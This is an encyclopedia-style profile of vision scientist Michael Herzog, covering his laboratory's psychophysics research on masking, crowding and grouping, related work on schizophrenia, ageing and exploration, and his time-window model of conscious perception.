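# Michael H. Herzog: vision scientist and critic of consciousness theories

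## Who is Michael Herzog, and what does his laboratory do?

Michael H. Herzog (born 1964) is a German vision scientist and a professor at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, where he has headed the Laboratory of Psychophysics since 2004. Psychophysics is the measurement of how perception changes as an experimenter varies a physical stimulus. For example, an experimenter can find the dimmest light a person can see by dimming a light step by step and asking at each step whether the person still sees it. Most of Herzog's papers concern how the brain groups, masks and integrates what the eye receives. He has also argued, in a smaller set of papers and a 2026 book, that leading theories of consciousness fail basic tests.

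Vision research is well suited to investigating that dispute because an experimenter can control whether an observer consciously sees a target without changing the target itself, by altering something beside it or just after it on the screen. People feel that they are conscious at every moment, but according to the Herzog laboratory's entry in EPFL's *BMI Brochure 2021* (2021), the brain integrates information unconsciously for several hundred milliseconds before a conscious percept emerges. If that is right, anyone with a theory of consciousness has to explain what changes when the percept emerges.

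### From graph theory to vision

Herzog studied mathematics, biology and philosophy at Erlangen, Tübingen and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to his own account in *Michael Herzog* (2023), a profile for GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science. He finished his mathematics diploma first, in 1992, with a thesis on the automorphism groups of Hamming graphs. A Hamming graph has a point for every string of a given length and a line between any two strings that differ in exactly one place. For strings of three binary digits, the graph is a cube. An automorphism is a rearrangement of the points that preserves the lines. In 1993 he finished a philosophy thesis on representation and intentionality, the property by which a thought or an image is about something.

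His doctorate in biology was on perceptual learning, which is improvement at a perceptual task through practice. Manfred Fahle in Tübingen and Tomaso Poggio at MIT supervised it, and the thesis list in EPFL's *Herzog Publications* dates it to 1996. In his first journal papers, from 1997 on, he and Fahle studied how feedback affects learning when people practise a fine visual judgement.

In 1998 and 1999 Herzog was a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech under Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who was already studying consciousness and who later defended integrated information theory, one of the theories Herzog criticizes. At Caltech Herzog studied timing and how the brain combines features. This work led to a 2001 paper on shine-through, a masking illusion that became one of his main tools. He then spent five years in Fahle's department at the University of Bremen, where he completed his habilitation,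 the German qualification for a professorship, in 2002. Near the end of that time, he held a one-year professorship in neurobiopsychology at Osnabrück.

EPFL appointed Herzog in 2004. He seems to have founded his laboratory there: the EPFL School of Life Sciences' *2010 Annual Report* (2011) says he "has established his lab" at the Brain Mind Institute, and the earliest doctorate among the former students on his staff page, EPFL's *Michael Herzog*, dates from 2007, about when a new group would graduate its first student. He was still an associate professor in 2010 and became a full professor in July 2015. The ETH Board's *Strategic topics with a focus on the next performance period* (2015) records 14 professorial appointments at the two federal institutes, made at a retreat on 8 and 9 July, and NCCR-Synapsy's *Michael Herzog nominated Full Professor of Life Sciences at EPFL* (2015) lists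 Herzog among the eight who went to EPFL. NCCR-Synapsy, a Swiss research network on mental illness, described his core question as why humans effortlessly perceive a world full of complex objects when computer vision cannot, a contrast that was sharper in 2015 than it is now.

### Verniers, masks and networks

Much of the laboratory's work uses the vernier, a figure made of two vertical bars, one above the other, with a small sideways offset. The observer reports whether the lower bar lies to the left or right of the upper one. The experimenter shrinks the offset until the answers become unreliable, and the threshold is the smallest offset at which the observer still reaches a set score. Every answer is right or wrong, so the experimenter doesn't have to rely on the observer's description of what the display looked like. The task is also sensitive, since practised observers can detect offsets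 smaller than the spacing of the light receptors in the eye.

In visual masking, a brief stimulus becomes less visible because another appears just before, with or after it. *Electrophysiological Correlates of Visual Backward Masking in Schizotypy* (Favrod, Sierro and Mohr, 2016) describes a version in which a vernier flashes up, a blank interval follows, and then a grating (a set of parallel bars) appears as the mask. Observers still have to report the direction of the vernier's offset. This would be easy without the grating, so any drop in performance measures the grating's effect.

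Crowding is the difficulty of identifying a target, mostly in peripheral vision, when other elements surround it. It requires no delay between the target and those elements. A reader who fixes on one word of this line will struggle to make out the middle letter of a word further along, though the same letter would be legible alone at the same distance. In a 2008 abstract listed among EPFL's *Related publications (104)*, Herzog and his student Bilge Sayim reported that just two lines, one on either side of a vernier, made its offset much harder to judge.

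Whether flankers make a target harder to see depends partly on perceptual grouping, in which the visual system joins separate elements into one figure or pattern, as when twelve dots in a ring look like a circle. If the flankers group with one another but not with the target, the target may become easier to see. Under some conditions, adding more flankers restores performance, an effect known as uncrowding.

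Grouping also bears on what kind of network the visual system could be. In a feedforward network, signals pass from input to output without loops. For example, a layer that detects edges passes its result to a layer that detects corners and receives nothing back. A recurrent network has loops, so a unit's activity can later influence that same unit. The smallest example is a single unit connected to itself, which can stay active after its input stops. According to EPFL's profile of the laboratory, the feedforward account "falls short" of explaining the group's results. The distinction is also part of Herzog's case against theories that tie consciousness to loops.

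Most of this work starts with behavioural tests, and the laboratory adds other methods when a threshold alone cannot answer the question. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from the scalp with millisecond precision. Functional magnetic resonance imaging locates activity better but follows it more slowly. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a magnetic pulse through the skull briefly disturbs the cortex beneath at a moment the experimenter chooses. Johannes Rüter, Thomas Kammer and Herzog used TMS in 2010 to time how the brain combines features. According to the EPFL School of Life Sciences, pulses could alter the outcome over a period of about half a second, but had no effect when the features did not interfere with each other. The lack of effect in that case makes it unlikely that the pulse merely distracted people. The laboratory also uses mathematical models to test whether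 a proposed mechanism could produce the data.

### Patients, tennis players and the ageing eye

The laboratory tests healthy students, athletes, elderly people and psychiatric patients with these displays, according to LIMNA's *Michael Herzog*, a profile for a Lausanne research alliance on metabolism and nutrition. The athletes include expert tennis players, who once rated rackets for three EPFL laboratories and scored carbon above wood.

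The work with patients is mostly about schizophrenia. In a 2010 masking study, patients and their relatives both did worse than healthy controls. Herzog's group took this as a sign that the deficit has a genetic basis and proposed the task as an endophenotype, a measurable trait that marks inherited risk even in people without the illness. Such a marker would be useful because single genes contribute so little to schizophrenia.

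To study healthy ageing, the group gives older people perceptual and cognitive tests, asks about their lifestyle and diet, analyses their metabolites, and looks for correlations among these measures. Its most unexpected result, which it keeps finding, is that how well someone does on one visual test mostly does not predict how well they do on another. The laboratory's publication list, EPFL's *Prof. Michael Herzog*, includes a 2019 paper reporting no evidence for a common factor in the vision of healthy older people, a 2023 paper with the same conclusion for mild cognitive impairment, and a 2024 paper in which older adults' abilities correlated weakly although their performance stayed stable over the long term. In *Individual differences in visual (mis)perception*, a doctoral project at the laboratory, Cretenoud measured how strongly people succumb to various illusions and likewise concluded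 that vision involves many specific factors and no strong general one.

One objection is that behavioural tests also measure attention, motivation and speed of response, and that this noise hides a real common factor. Morea, Garobbio and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the relationship between ssVEP and psychophysical measures of contrast sensitivity*, tried to remove this noise. They gave 35 healthy young adults three tests with striped patterns, which measured the faintest stripes, the finest stripes and the smallest difference in orientation each person could detect. Then they measured the same three abilities without asking for any response. The participants watched a pattern that reversed 20 times a second, which produces an EEG signal at the same rate over the back of the head. The signal shrinks as the stripes get fainter or finer, and the threshold is the point where it can no longer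 be distinguished from background noise.

The EEG correlations were lower than the behavioural ones, but they should have been higher if non-visual noise had been hiding a common factor. Correlations between the behavioural tests ranged in size from 0.36 to 0.45. Those between the EEG tests ranged from 0.06 to 0.33, and none was statistically significant. Behavioural and EEG measures of the same ability also correlated weakly if at all (0.17 for contrast, 0.17 for fineness, −0.04 for orientation). Morea and colleagues suggest that attention and motivation, which a person brings to every behavioural test, may have raised the behavioural correlations.

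Unreliable measurement is not enough to explain this. The two contrast tests had reliabilities of 0.63 and 0.70, so two measures of exactly the same ability would still correlate at about 0.66. But with only 35 people, an observed correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one above 0.4. The flicker may also engage different pathways from a still image, and scalp electrodes can miss weak responses near threshold. The EEG study therefore does not rule out a modest common factor. Together with the earlier work on larger sets of tests, though, it suggests that a single eye test is a poor summary of how well someone sees.

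### How people explore: the work with Wulfram Gerstner

Herzog's longest-running partnership outside vision is with Wulfram Gerstner, who heads EPFL's Laboratory of Computational Neuroscience. They study reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Gerstner models spiking neurons and the rules by which their connections change. Herzog's group contributes the human experiments, and two of the doctoral students he supervised, He Xu and Wei-Hsiang Lin, co-authored the joint work.

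An early question was what makes people keep exploring when no reward is in sight. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, found that seeking novelty (places people had rarely visited) explained their choices better than seeking surprise (events that differed from what they expected) or exploring at random. They cautioned that people asked to map an environment as accurately as possible, rather than find a reward in it, might do better to seek out whatever they are least sure of.

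Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, then built a task in which seeking novelty is a disadvantage. Participants moved through 61 images by choosing one of three disks under each. Six images formed a path to a goal and two were traps. From the fourth image on the path, one disk led to a set of 50 other images, where most choices led at random to another of the 50. Like television static, this region always shows something new but offers nothing to learn. A program that seeks information eventually stops returning there, while one that seeks novelty or surprise keeps going back.

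The participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and had to reach a goal five times. The layout meant that practically everyone would find the same goal each time, but its value differed from person to person. Only those whose goal was worth less than 4 francs had reason to hope for more.

The team analysed data from 57 of the 63 recruits. The less the known goal was worth, the longer people searched before returning to it (the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.67 to −0.27) and the more time they spent in the random region. Some people in the 4-franc group kept wandering there even though they had nothing to gain. The 2-franc group did not shorten its searches from the second round to the fifth, though the evidence for no change is only moderate (Bayes factor 3.7). Not knowing the route doesn't obviously explain this, since 30 of the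 57 could reconstruct the whole path afterwards.

A model in which novelty-seeking increases with the expected reward reproduced these patterns. Modirshanechi and colleagues call this a check on a model already fitted to the data, not a prediction. The 2-franc group had reason to search, because better goals did exist, but they fell short of the ideal by returning to a region where they were no longer learning anything.

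### The other collaborators

Gerstner also co-wrote Herzog's first published argument about consciousness, the "small network argument" of 2007. The third author was Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of science with whom Herzog had written a popular article on the mind in 2005.

Adrien Doerig and Aaron Schurger are Herzog's main collaborators on his later criticism of consciousness theories. Doerig trained in neuroscience and physics, completed his doctorate in Herzog's laboratory in 2020, and brought artificial neural networks to its work on crowding. He is now a professor at the Freie Universität Berlin, according to author notes at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. Schurger, of Chapman University in California, studied computer science before a Princeton doctorate in psychology and neuroscience. He researches how conscious and unconscious processing differ when a stimulus is barely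 perceptible. Both are co-authors of the 2026 book. Kathryn Hess, an EPFL mathematician who applies algebraic topology to the structure of neural circuits, worked with the three of them on the 2019 "unfolding argument", which is about whether a network's wiring can matter to consciousness if its behaviour stays the same.

Haluk Öğmen and Gregory Francis are also recurring co-authors on Herzog's vision papers. Herzog and Öğmen have studied how features travel with a moving object instead of staying where they fell on the retina. Herzog and Francis have worked on computational models of masking and crowding, and they wrote a statistics textbook with Aaron Clarke, a former postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory.

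## What did his experiments on masking, crowding and grouping show?

Most of Herzog's experiments on vision test a standard model that Herzog and Clarke (2014) describe as a chain of stages in *Why vision is not both hierarchical and feedforward*. Cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eye first reach the cortex, respond to edges and lines in small patches of the visual field. Each cell at the next stage pools the output of several neighbouring cells, so it covers a larger patch and responds to something more complex. For example, a cell that responds to squares would collect signals from cells that respond to horizontal and vertical lines. Several stages later, cells respond to whole objects. The chain is feedforward, so later stages cannot recover detail that an earlier one has lost.

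There is good evidence for this model. People can detect an animal in a scene in under 150 milliseconds, which leaves time for only one or two nerve impulses per cortical area. The model also explains crowding, because a cell that pools a target with its neighbours mixes up their features. If pooling causes crowding, only flankers near the target should matter. Bouma's law, the usual rule of thumb, sets the limit at about half the target's distance from the point of fixation. Adding flankers should also make the target harder to see, or at least no easier. If a cell simply averages the target with its flankers, the target contributes half of the result when there is one flanker and an eighth when there are seven.

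### Feature inheritance and shine-through

Herzog's first evidence against this model came from masking. A vernier appears for 10 or 20 milliseconds, then a grating of straight bars replaces it for about 300. If the grating has only a few bars, observers do not see the vernier, but the straight bars look slightly offset, an effect known as feature inheritance. Herzog, Fahle and Koch found in *Spatial aspects of object formation revealed by a new illusion, shine-through* (2001) that with more than seven bars, the vernier becomes visible as a separate object that seems to shine through the grating.

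This is odd because the large grating contains the small one and should mask at least as well. *Visual backward masking* (Hermens and Ernst, 2008) reports that observers judged a 20-millisecond vernier correctly about 58% of the time when five bars followed it, barely above the 50% they would get by guessing. With more than eleven bars, they reached about 91%.

The layout of the mask matters as well as its size. *Spatial processing and visual backward masking* (Herzog, 2008) reviews experiments in which a 25-bar grating raised the vernier threshold by a factor of 5.5. Four extra lines, shown without the grating, raised it by only about 1.5. If the two effects multiplied, showing both together would raise the threshold about eightfold, but it rose more than 31-fold and the vernier was largely invisible. When the group extended the four lines into two full rows of 25, one above the grating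 and one below, most of the extra masking disappeared, even though the original four lines were still there.

Herzog attributes this to grouping, in which lines in a row form a separate figure and don't interfere with the vernier the way a lone line does. Herzog and Fahle (2002), in *Effects of grouping in contextual modulation*, had already used shine-through to study how surroundings alter the perception of a target. Many researchers attributed such effects to interactions between neurons tuned to orientation, but orientation can't explain why four lines interfere and fifty do not, since all of them are vertical. The effect is short-lived, however, and a blank gap of just 10 milliseconds between the vernier and the grating nearly abolishes the influence of the extra lines.

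A 2008 model by Hermens, Luksys, Gerstner, Herzog and Ernst traces shine-through to the edges of the grating. Hermens and Ernst set out the mechanism with two layers of model neurons, one that excites its neighbours and one that inhibits them. Activity in the excitatory layer follows the equation

τₑ ∂Aₑ/∂t = −Aₑ + hₑ[wₑₑ(Aₑ ∗ Wₑ) − wᵢₑ(Aᵢ ∗ Wᵢ) + I]

Here Aₑ and Aᵢ are the activities of the excitatory and inhibitory layers at each position, and I is the stimulus after a filter has sharpened its contrasts. The symbol ∗ represents the spread of activity to neighbouring positions, with W setting how far it spreads and w how strongly it acts. The function hₑ sets negative totals to zero, and τₑ determines how quickly activity fades once nothing sustains it. The inhibitory layer follows a matching equation.

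Active neighbours on both sides inhibit a bar in the middle of the grating. A bar at the end has neighbours on only one side, so it stays strongly active and suppresses whatever lies close by. The end bars of a five-bar grating are close enough to the fading trace of the vernier to suppress it completely, but those of a 25-bar grating are too far away.

If this is right, sliding the large grating sideways until one end nears the vernier should bring masking back. The model predicted that thresholds would rise sharply at shifts of more than 1,600 arcseconds (a little under half a degree). Hermens tested this on herself. Her thresholds began to rise at about that point, and at 2,300 arcseconds she could no longer do the task, but this is weak evidence because she was the only observer and knew the prediction.

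The model has no separate step for grouping, so in masking, "grouping" may only describe the effect of inhibition between neighbours. Its loops run within and between its two layers, without signals from higher visual areas. The model tracks only how long the vernier's trace survives, not the direction of the offset, so it explains shine-through better than feature inheritance. *The mechanisms of feature inheritance as predicted by a systems-level model* says the cause of feature inheritance is still unclear and proposes an alternative explanation based on attention.

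### Why shine-through became a test in schizophrenia research

Shine-through is useful in the clinic because it is easy to control and gives a cleaner signal than most cognitive tests. In *The Shine-Through Masking Paradigm Is a Potential Endophenotype of Schizophrenia*, Chkonia, Roinishvili and colleagues (2010) compared 62 patients, 39 unaffected first-degree relatives and 38 healthy controls, and found deficits in both the patients and their relatives. *Schizophrenia and visual backward masking* (2013) reports that the deficits were stable over a year and that adolescents with psychosis already had them. Depressed patients and abstinent alcoholics did not have these deficits.

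People with bipolar and schizoaffective disorder also did poorly on the test, so it seems to detect a range of psychoses and wouldn't be a good way to diagnose schizophrenia specifically. Patients' relatives have deficits too, but families share homes as well as genes, so this alone can't prove a genetic cause. Most researchers had blamed the magnocellular system, a fast pathway from the eye, for the deficits. The 2013 paper instead proposes "a general deficit of target enhancement", meaning that patients' brains do too little to strengthen a brief signal.

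### Uncrowding

In 2012 and 2013, Mauro Manassi, Bilge Sayim and Herzog found an effect similar to shine-through with elements that appear at the same time as the target. They showed a vernier 9 degrees to the right of fixation, a little less than the width of a fist at arm's length. According to Herzog and Clarke, observers judged the vernier easily when it was alone but did much worse when the outline of a square surrounded it, which is ordinary crowding. When the team added three more squares on each side, making a row of seven, performance returned almost to the level for the vernier alone.

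Under Bouma's law, only elements within 4.5 degrees of the vernier should interfere with it. Herzog (2022) reports in *The Irreducibility of Vision* that the row of squares spanned 17 degrees and that performance improved gradually as the row grew. Observers were judging an offset of only 1 or 2 arcminutes, at most a five-hundredth of the row's length.

Simple pooling can't produce this. The square around the vernier never changes, so a cell that pools only the vernier and that square receives the same input in every display. A cell with a larger pool receives more irrelevant lines as the row grows. Neither cell receives any more information about the offset. Crowding returned when the team rotated the flanking squares into diamonds, so the amount of material on the screen doesn't explain the effect either. Manassi and colleagues argue that the central square groups with a row of similar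 squares, which leaves the vernier on its own, but does not group with diamonds.

Crowding by plain lines also depends on grouping. Malania, Herzog and Westheimer (2007), in *Grouping of contextual elements that affect vernier thresholds*, found that one line on each side of a vernier in central vision raised thresholds threefold or more, with the largest increase when the lines were as long as the vernier. Adding more lines to each side lowered thresholds if the lines were longer or shorter than the vernier, but not if they were the same length. In the 2012 experiments, most flankers raised thresholds between two and eight times, while lines with staggered ends, which look like more verniers, raised them about thirtyfold. These figures come from *On the contrast dependence of crowding*, a 2021 paper that tries to explain the effect of the ordinary flankers by their contrast energy and acknowledges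 that its method cannot account for the staggered ones.

EEG recordings suggest that the brain takes time to group the elements. Herzog reports a study in which observers did best with long flankers, less well with short ones and worst with flankers as long as the vernier. An early EEG response, the P1, was weakest for short flankers, as one would expect if it reflected the amount of light. A later response, the N1, was stronger for short flankers than for equal-length ones, so its order across the three conditions matched performance.

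### Which models can reproduce uncrowding?

In 2019 and 2020 Doerig, Herzog and their colleagues ran computer models on crowding displays. Only models with a dedicated grouping stage reproduced the effects of the whole configuration. Capsule networks reproduced these effects, but feedforward networks trained to recognize objects did not. A capsule network contains loops through which groups of units repeatedly adjust to one another until their outputs give a consistent interpretation of the image.

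In *Shrinking Bouma's window*, Bornet, Doerig and colleagues (2021) used a genetic algorithm to choose displays, to address the possible objection that the laboratory had picked ones on which pooling models were bound to fail. The task, which Erik Van der Burg and colleagues had devised for people, was to judge which way a bar tilted among 284 horizontal and vertical bars. The algorithm started with 20 random displays, kept the four on which the observer did best, mixed them to produce new ones, and repeated this for six generations. The flankers that changed consistently over the generations must have been the ones that affected performance. For people, these were mostly the target's nearest neighbours, which covered a far smaller area than Bouma's law implies.

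Bornet and colleagues replaced the people with seven models. The four based on pooling, including a feedforward network, failed because the algorithm either found no displays that steadily helped them or picked out too many flankers. The three with a grouping stage, including a capsule network and LAMINART, succeeded. LAMINART links aligned edges into contours and moves connected contours to a separate layer. If the flankers move without the target, they no longer interfere with it. The researchers could make pooling models match people on the dense displays by shrinking the pooling range, but those models then failed on displays with only four flankers.

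The comparison was qualitative. Among the successful models, capsule networks are hard to train, and LAMINART finds too many false contours in natural images. So the study supports a grouping stage but doesn't show how the brain carries it out.

### The defence of pooling

Ruth Rosenholtz, a vision scientist at MIT, co-wrote the 2019 comparison and is the best-known defender of pooling. In *Challenges to pooling models of crowding* (2019), Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari argue that critics have mostly refuted crude versions that average a handful of features. A realistic model would pool about a thousand. Their Texture Tiling Model measures statistics such as how often two orientations occur together, within many overlapping patches that grow larger with distance from fixation. To show what information survives, they generate "mongrels", scrambled images with the same statistics as the original.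 If a person can easily do a task on the mongrels, the model predicts that the task is easy in peripheral vision.

They attribute Manassi and colleagues' results to cueing. Crowding leaves observers unsure which feature belongs where. A vernier among much longer lines is the only short item, so the observer knows which signal to use, but lines of the same length as the vernier remove this cue. Extra flankers may sometimes help by forming a clearer group, which provides a better cue. On this account, grouping affects the final decision but not the pooling of features. Herzog's group thinks grouping acts earlier, by determining which features are pooled.

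Cueing can only work if pooling preserves the direction of the offset. Rosenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that pooling seems to lose this information for some vernier displays, since adding flankers made their model's representation of the target worse. This is the most serious problem for their account, although it applies to one set of statistics and a better set might fix it.

The laboratory's own reply is weaker. Bornet and colleagues point out that the array of bars could not have guided people to the target, because the target was not at the array's centre. That rules out a cue from the shape of the array, but Rosenholtz and colleagues meant a cue from the contrast between target and flankers.

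### A dispute about hidden surfaces

If grouping determines what gets crowded, changing how people group a display should change their performance even when the lines near the target stay the same. Cathleen Moore and Qingzi Zheng tested this in 2024. Long lines beside a vernier crowd it less than short ones, but cutting gaps in the long lines brings the crowding back. Moore and Zheng added discs with a wedge missing, placed so that two bars would seem to cover the gaps. Crowding should have eased if people saw the long lines continuing behind the bars, but it did not, and Moore and Zheng questioned the role of grouping.

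Schwetlick, Manassi and colleagues (2025), in *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?*, reply that people using peripheral vision never saw the bars. Fifteen observers rated the displays from 1 (one long grating) to 5 (three separate gratings), and the display with the discs averaged about 4. LAMINART, which does not represent hidden surfaces, also reproduced Moore and Zheng's results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 between its output and human accuracy.

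The ratings are unreliable, though. Unbroken long lines with the same discs also averaged about 4, and a single person's ratings of the same display differed by 1.94 on average, more than the 1.6 expected if ratings were picked at random from a five-point scale. It's safer to conclude that observers had no stable impression of the display than that they saw three gratings. Either way, Moore and Zheng's manipulation probably didn't work as intended, so its failure provides little evidence about grouping.

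The exchange also exposes a risk in the grouping account. Unless researchers measure grouping separately, they can attribute any failed prediction to a display that didn't group as expected. On this account, a target is crowded when it seems to belong with its flankers and not when it stands apart, which Schwetlick and colleagues themselves call "almost trivial or tautological" as a claim about perception. They did measure grouping separately, but only after they had the result.

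### Does uncrowding require feedback?

Herzog and his colleagues take the slowness of grouping as a sign that higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. Herzog and Clarke cite an experiment in which the lines beside a vernier were either alone or part of drawn boxes. The boxes made no difference when the display lasted up to 120 milliseconds, but beyond 160 milliseconds they crowded the vernier less than the lines alone did. Reading a vernier from V1 should take only about 50 milliseconds. The remaining 110 would allow at least 11 further steps at 10 milliseconds per connection. This calculation treats the display's duration as the processing time, but the brain continues processing after the display vanishes.

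Morea, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of vision*, separated the two. They confirmed that boxes crowd as strongly as plain lines when shown for 20 milliseconds, but less strongly when shown for 160. Then they showed the boxes alone for 20 milliseconds, left the screen blank for 120, and showed the boxes again with the vernier for another 20. Crowding fell about as much as it had with the long display, although the boxes had been visible for a total of only 40 milliseconds. Previewing plain lines did not help, and neither did showing the boxes again afterwards. The benefit was still detectable after a blank of one second, but not after a second and a half.

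A general warning or a flicker can't explain the result, because the vernier always appeared in the same place and only some previews helped. A further experiment, with another figure inserted between the preview and the test, is less convincing. Morea and colleagues report that coherent shapes preserved the benefit and scrambled boxes did not. But the benefit with scrambled boxes only just missed significance, and it did not differ reliably from the benefit with a plain rectangle, which they counted as preserved (p = 0.84).

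So grouping takes time, but that doesn't show what kind of network performs it. In 2022 Herzog wrote that no model in the feedforward tradition "even comes close" to handling these effects. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, have since found a feedforward model that shows uncrowding. They took VGG19, a feedforward network already trained to recognize objects, and trained it to judge verniers in images where the flankers were away from the vernier. Then they tested it with the vernier inside the flankers. When they trained only a final readout and left the rest of the network fixed, accuracy fell to chance with any flankers, as the laboratory's earlier tests would suggest. When they let the whole network adjust, accuracy dropped with one flanker and rose again as more were added.

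Doshi and colleagues never trained the network on a crowded vernier, so an earlier objection from Bornet and colleagues doesn't quite apply. Bornet and colleagues had argued that a feedforward network trained to reproduce a crowding result would be scientifically "stale", since a large enough network can imitate almost anything. But the effect is unreliable. Typically one training run in eight failed, and only about two of the other seven showed clear uncrowding. AlexNet, an older feedforward network, could not learn the crowded task.

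Newer designs do not group well without being trained to either. A related task is to find a smooth contour among scattered line segments, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. A readout from the fixed features of ResNet-50 reached about 69%, and one from a vision transformer reached 58%. AlexNet reached 94% after Doshi and colleagues retrained it for the task, so training evidently matters at least as much as architecture. Doshi and colleagues do not suggest that people learn to see contours this way, and they expect feedback to play some part in the brain.

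Adding feedback doesn't guarantee success either. In *Visual crowding illustrates the inadequacy of local vs. global*, Clarke, Herzog and Francis (2014) tested three models that process the whole image, two of them with feedback, and none reproduced the human results. They concluded that a modeller learns very little from calling a system "feedback", because there are countless ways to build a feedback system.

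Uncrowding therefore rules out simple local pooling, but it does not show that vision needs feedback. The preview effect is harder for a purely feedforward model to explain, because the visual system has to retain the boxes for up to a second. Loops could do that, but so could slowly fading activity. LAMINART has loops but still loses the benefit when the blank lasts longer than 120 milliseconds. Doshi and colleagues tested their network only on single images, so it is still unknown whether a feedforward model could show the preview effect.

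## How did research on vision lead him to consciousness?

In masking, what people see depends on something that appears afterwards, so the brain must wait before it settles on a percept. Herzog's laboratory tried to measure this delay, and the results led him to a theory about when percepts become conscious. He had also approached consciousness through philosophy, arguing in 2007 that several theories of the time implied that a handful of neurons would be conscious.

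### Two verniers seen as one

If a green disk immediately replaces a red one, people see a single yellow disk. This effect, called feature fusion, also happens with verniers. When one vernier immediately follows another with the opposite offset, observers see a single vernier that looks almost straight. *Invisibility and interpretation* (Herzog, Hermens and Öğmen, 2014) describes a test in which observers knew about the display and had to say which of the two verniers was offset to the right. They were correct about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

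If a row of 25 verniers replaces the second vernier, the first becomes visible, much as in shine-through, so the visual system isn't simply too slow to separate the two. The brain also registers each fused vernier precisely. In a sequence of three, doubling the luminance of a 5-millisecond vernier gave it as much influence on the percept as doubling its duration, although observers could not tell how many verniers had been shown.

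In *Long-lasting modulation of feature integration by transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2009), Scharnowski and colleagues used fusion to find out how long the brain keeps the two offsets apart. They showed each vernier for 30 milliseconds and adjusted the second until an observer's answers matched each vernier half the time. Then they applied a magnetic pulse over the visual cortex at different delays. Pulses within 120 milliseconds of the start made the second vernier dominate the answers. Later pulses made the first dominate and still had an effect at about 400 milliseconds (published figures for the limit range from 370 to 420).

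If the brain had already merged the offsets, a pulse could only have weakened the merged signal. Observers would then have guessed, which also gives a score of 50%. A shift towards one vernier means that the brain was still storing the two offsets separately. Since observers never see the separate offsets, Herzog and his colleagues conclude that the fused percept cannot become conscious until about 400 milliseconds have passed.

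The pulse might instead have altered the memory of something people had already seen. Rüter, Kammer and Herzog found in 2010 that pulses have no effect when the features stay separate, so a general effect on memory is unlikely. But people report what they saw at the end of a trial, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence of when they saw it.

### Offsets that travel along a stream

The sequential metacontrast paradigm measures a similar delay without magnetic pulses. A vertical line appears for 20 milliseconds, followed by pairs of lines that appear further and further out on either side. Observers see two streams of lines moving apart, but they don't see the central line because the next lines mask it. If the central line is a vernier, its offset seems to belong to the moving lines, even though those lines are all straight.

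In *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (2019), Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog offset one of the later lines in the opposite direction to the central line. Ten observers watched 18 pairs of lines over 750 milliseconds and reported which way the left-hand stream was offset. Their score was the percentage of answers that matched the central line's offset. The researchers sized the offsets so that this score was about 75% when only the central line was offset and about 25% when only the later line was. A score near 50% therefore meant that the two offsets had cancelled out.

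When the later offset came at 290 or 450 milliseconds, the score was around 50%. At 570 milliseconds it dropped to around 25%, which means people were reporting the later offset alone. The researchers then explained the display to the same observers and asked them to report only the central offset. Nobody could do this when the later offset came at 290 milliseconds, and only about half could when it came at 450. So the offsets combine whether or not the observer wants them to, over a period that varies from person to person.

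These results could mean that offsets combine less and less as the time between them grows. To test this, the team showed a central offset, a second in the opposite direction at 330 milliseconds, and a third at 490 milliseconds in the same direction as the central one. The second offset was twice as close to the third as to the central one, in both time and space. Yet it cancelled the central offset, and observers could report the third separately. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that offsets combine only if they fall within the same window of time, which closes at about 450 milliseconds.

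When the central line was straight, leaving no central offset to cancel, eight observers could still report the offsets at 330 and 490 milliseconds separately. This suggests that the two stay separate even when the earlier one has not lost its influence through cancellation. It also suggests that the window opens when the display begins, not when the first offset appears. In a longer display, three offsets before 450 milliseconds combined with each other, and so did three after it. Observers could still report a single offset on the other side of that boundary.

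The effects are large, but each experiment's analysis included only eight to ten observers, and the evidence for a sharp boundary comes partly from selected people. The researchers excluded two of the 11 participants in the three-offset experiment. For those two, an offset at 330 milliseconds did not cancel the central one (28.4%), while one at 490 milliseconds nearly did (45%), the reverse of what a window predicts. The test only makes sense for people whose window closes between those two times, which is a reason to exclude them, but the exclusion leaves open how common such a sharp boundary is.

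### The two-stage model

In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) had already proposed a theory that would explain such windows. It is a form of discrete perception, the view that conscious percepts arise at separate moments, after periods of unconscious processing. One of their main examples is the colour phi illusion. Two disks of different colours flash one after the other in different places, and people see a single disk that moves and changes colour halfway. Viewers cannot have seen the change before the second disk appeared, because until then nothing indicated its colour or position.

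People can see motion between two stimuli only 3 milliseconds apart. A camera taking a picture every 40 milliseconds would miss it, so the simplest discrete system, which takes snapshots at fixed intervals, doesn't fit the evidence. Herzog and colleagues therefore separate processing from perception. In the first stage, which can last up to 400 milliseconds, the brain analyses the scene unconsciously and almost continuously. In the second, all the features become conscious at once.

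On this model, duration is a feature like any other. The brain labels a line "green" and "50 milliseconds", and the person becomes conscious of both labels together, without having an experience that lasts 50 milliseconds. Herzog and colleagues compare this to a digital watch, which counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal but changes its display only once a minute. Unlike the watch, the brain has no fixed schedule. They suggest that a percept arises whenever brain activity settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor state.

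Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues turned the idea into a computer model. An ordinary decision model adds up evidence until it reaches a threshold, so it would decide on the central offset before a later one arrived. Their model gives each line its own store, in which evidence E changes according to

dE/dt = −E/τ + s(t)

Here s(t) is +1 while an offset in one direction is on the screen, −1 for the other direction, and 0 for a straight line. The constant τ determines how slowly the evidence leaks away. When the line disappears, the value in its store stays fixed. At the end of the window, the model adds up the stores and some noise, and the total determines whether it chooses left or right. Opposite offsets of equal strength add up to zero, so the noise alone determines the choice.

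The model reproduced the results of all four experiments. But the researchers chose the length of the window themselves (425 milliseconds, or 475 for observers who integrated for longer), so it doesn't explain why the window closes when it does.

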